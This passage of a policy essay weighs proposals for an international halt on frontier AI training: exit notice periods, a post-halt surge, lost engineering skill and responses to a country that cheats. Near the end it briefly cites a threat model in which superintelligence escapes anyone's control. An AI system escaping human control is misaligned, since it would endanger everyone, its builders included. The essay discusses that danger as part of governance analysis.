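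Uneven forgetting could distort the decision as well. A country whose engineers had stayed in practice would gain from ending the halt promptly, while a country whose engineers had drifted away would have a reason to ask for two more years. Each could present its preference as a judgment about safety. (This is an inference, and Finke doesn't discuss lost skill.)

The proposals also differ on how a country could leave. Finke suggests four months' notice, to give the others time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building a large data centre. In Finke's example, a country that left openly would need another four months to train its model, so the others would have eight months' warning. Scher and colleagues want a year's notice, and would require the departing country to hand over or disable its chips before leaving. This would give the others far longer, but only if the departing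 country cooperated. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

### A surge when the halt ends

Progress might build up during a halt and arrive all at once when it ended. Finke warns that developers who expected a halt to expire could spend its last months preparing. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a similar concern from Anthropic that companies under a limit on pretraining, the main stage of training, could use the time to find better training methods. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after five years the same amount of compute would achieve what had once required 243 times as much. Chips could also accumulate, which is why Scher and colleagues would let the coalition limit chip production.

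OpenAI's jump in 2026 may be a small example of catching up after a stall. gw suggests that the company failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied the research it had accumulated and used its idle compute. That would explain the sudden improvement even if AI wasn't speeding up research. But gw doesn't claim to be certain, and the researchers were free to work throughout, so the episode is evidence only about a halt that allows research to continue.

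Limits on only one part of AI development would leave plenty of room for progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but Lorica notes that they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a difference due largely to later training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that open-weight models with equally good pretraining still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If leading closed models behave similarly, a cap on pretraining alone could at most halve the speed of progress.

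The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 largely stopped the great powers from building new battleships, but aircraft kept improving, and by the Second World War the aircraft carrier had become the more important ship. The United States then built warships on a huge scale, but more because of the war than because the treaty had ended. The case is therefore better evidence that progress shifts to whatever a treaty leaves out than that a halt causes a surge once it ends.

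Lost skill would slow a surge after a halt. Teams that hadn't run a very large job for years would make mistakes and waste some of their first attempts, and the delay might be welcome if everyone was nervous about resuming. The parties could slow things further by raising the limit in steps, as Finke envisages. Each step would let engineers relearn the work at a manageable size and check whether predictions based on smaller models still held before anyone trained a much larger one.

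### Matching a cheat

As with the bomb, uneven forgetting is most dangerous when one party breaks out of the halt. If two countries both need four months to train a forbidden model and the second starts two months after the first, the country that cheated first is ahead for two months. If the second country has lost skill and needs 16 months, the lead grows to 14 months. A lead in AI could matter more than the same lead in bombs, because the first country could use its new model to help build a better one.

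Defenders of keeping skill and chips in place could reply that the ability to rebuild quickly protects against cheating. Jonathan Schell hoped that disarmed countries would deter one another by being able to rebuild their bombs, and parties to an AI halt might do the same. If everyone could catch up within weeks, nobody would gain much by cheating. On this view, governments should want their engineers to keep as much of their skill as possible, and should worry mainly about losing more of it than their rivals do.

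The reply is fairly good if governments mostly fear falling behind, but much weaker if they fear that a powerful enough AI would escape anyone's control. Scher and colleagues have the second danger in mind, and hold that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including its builder. If so, a second country that raced to match the one that cheated would double the number of dangerous projects.

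Scher and colleagues would rather stop a country that cheats than match its progress. Their draft allows sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres. They want large groups of chips kept in declared sites partly so that other countries could find and disable them quickly. This kind of deterrence works better when a breakout is slow, because the other parties need time to notice it, agree on what they have seen and act, and four months might not be enough.
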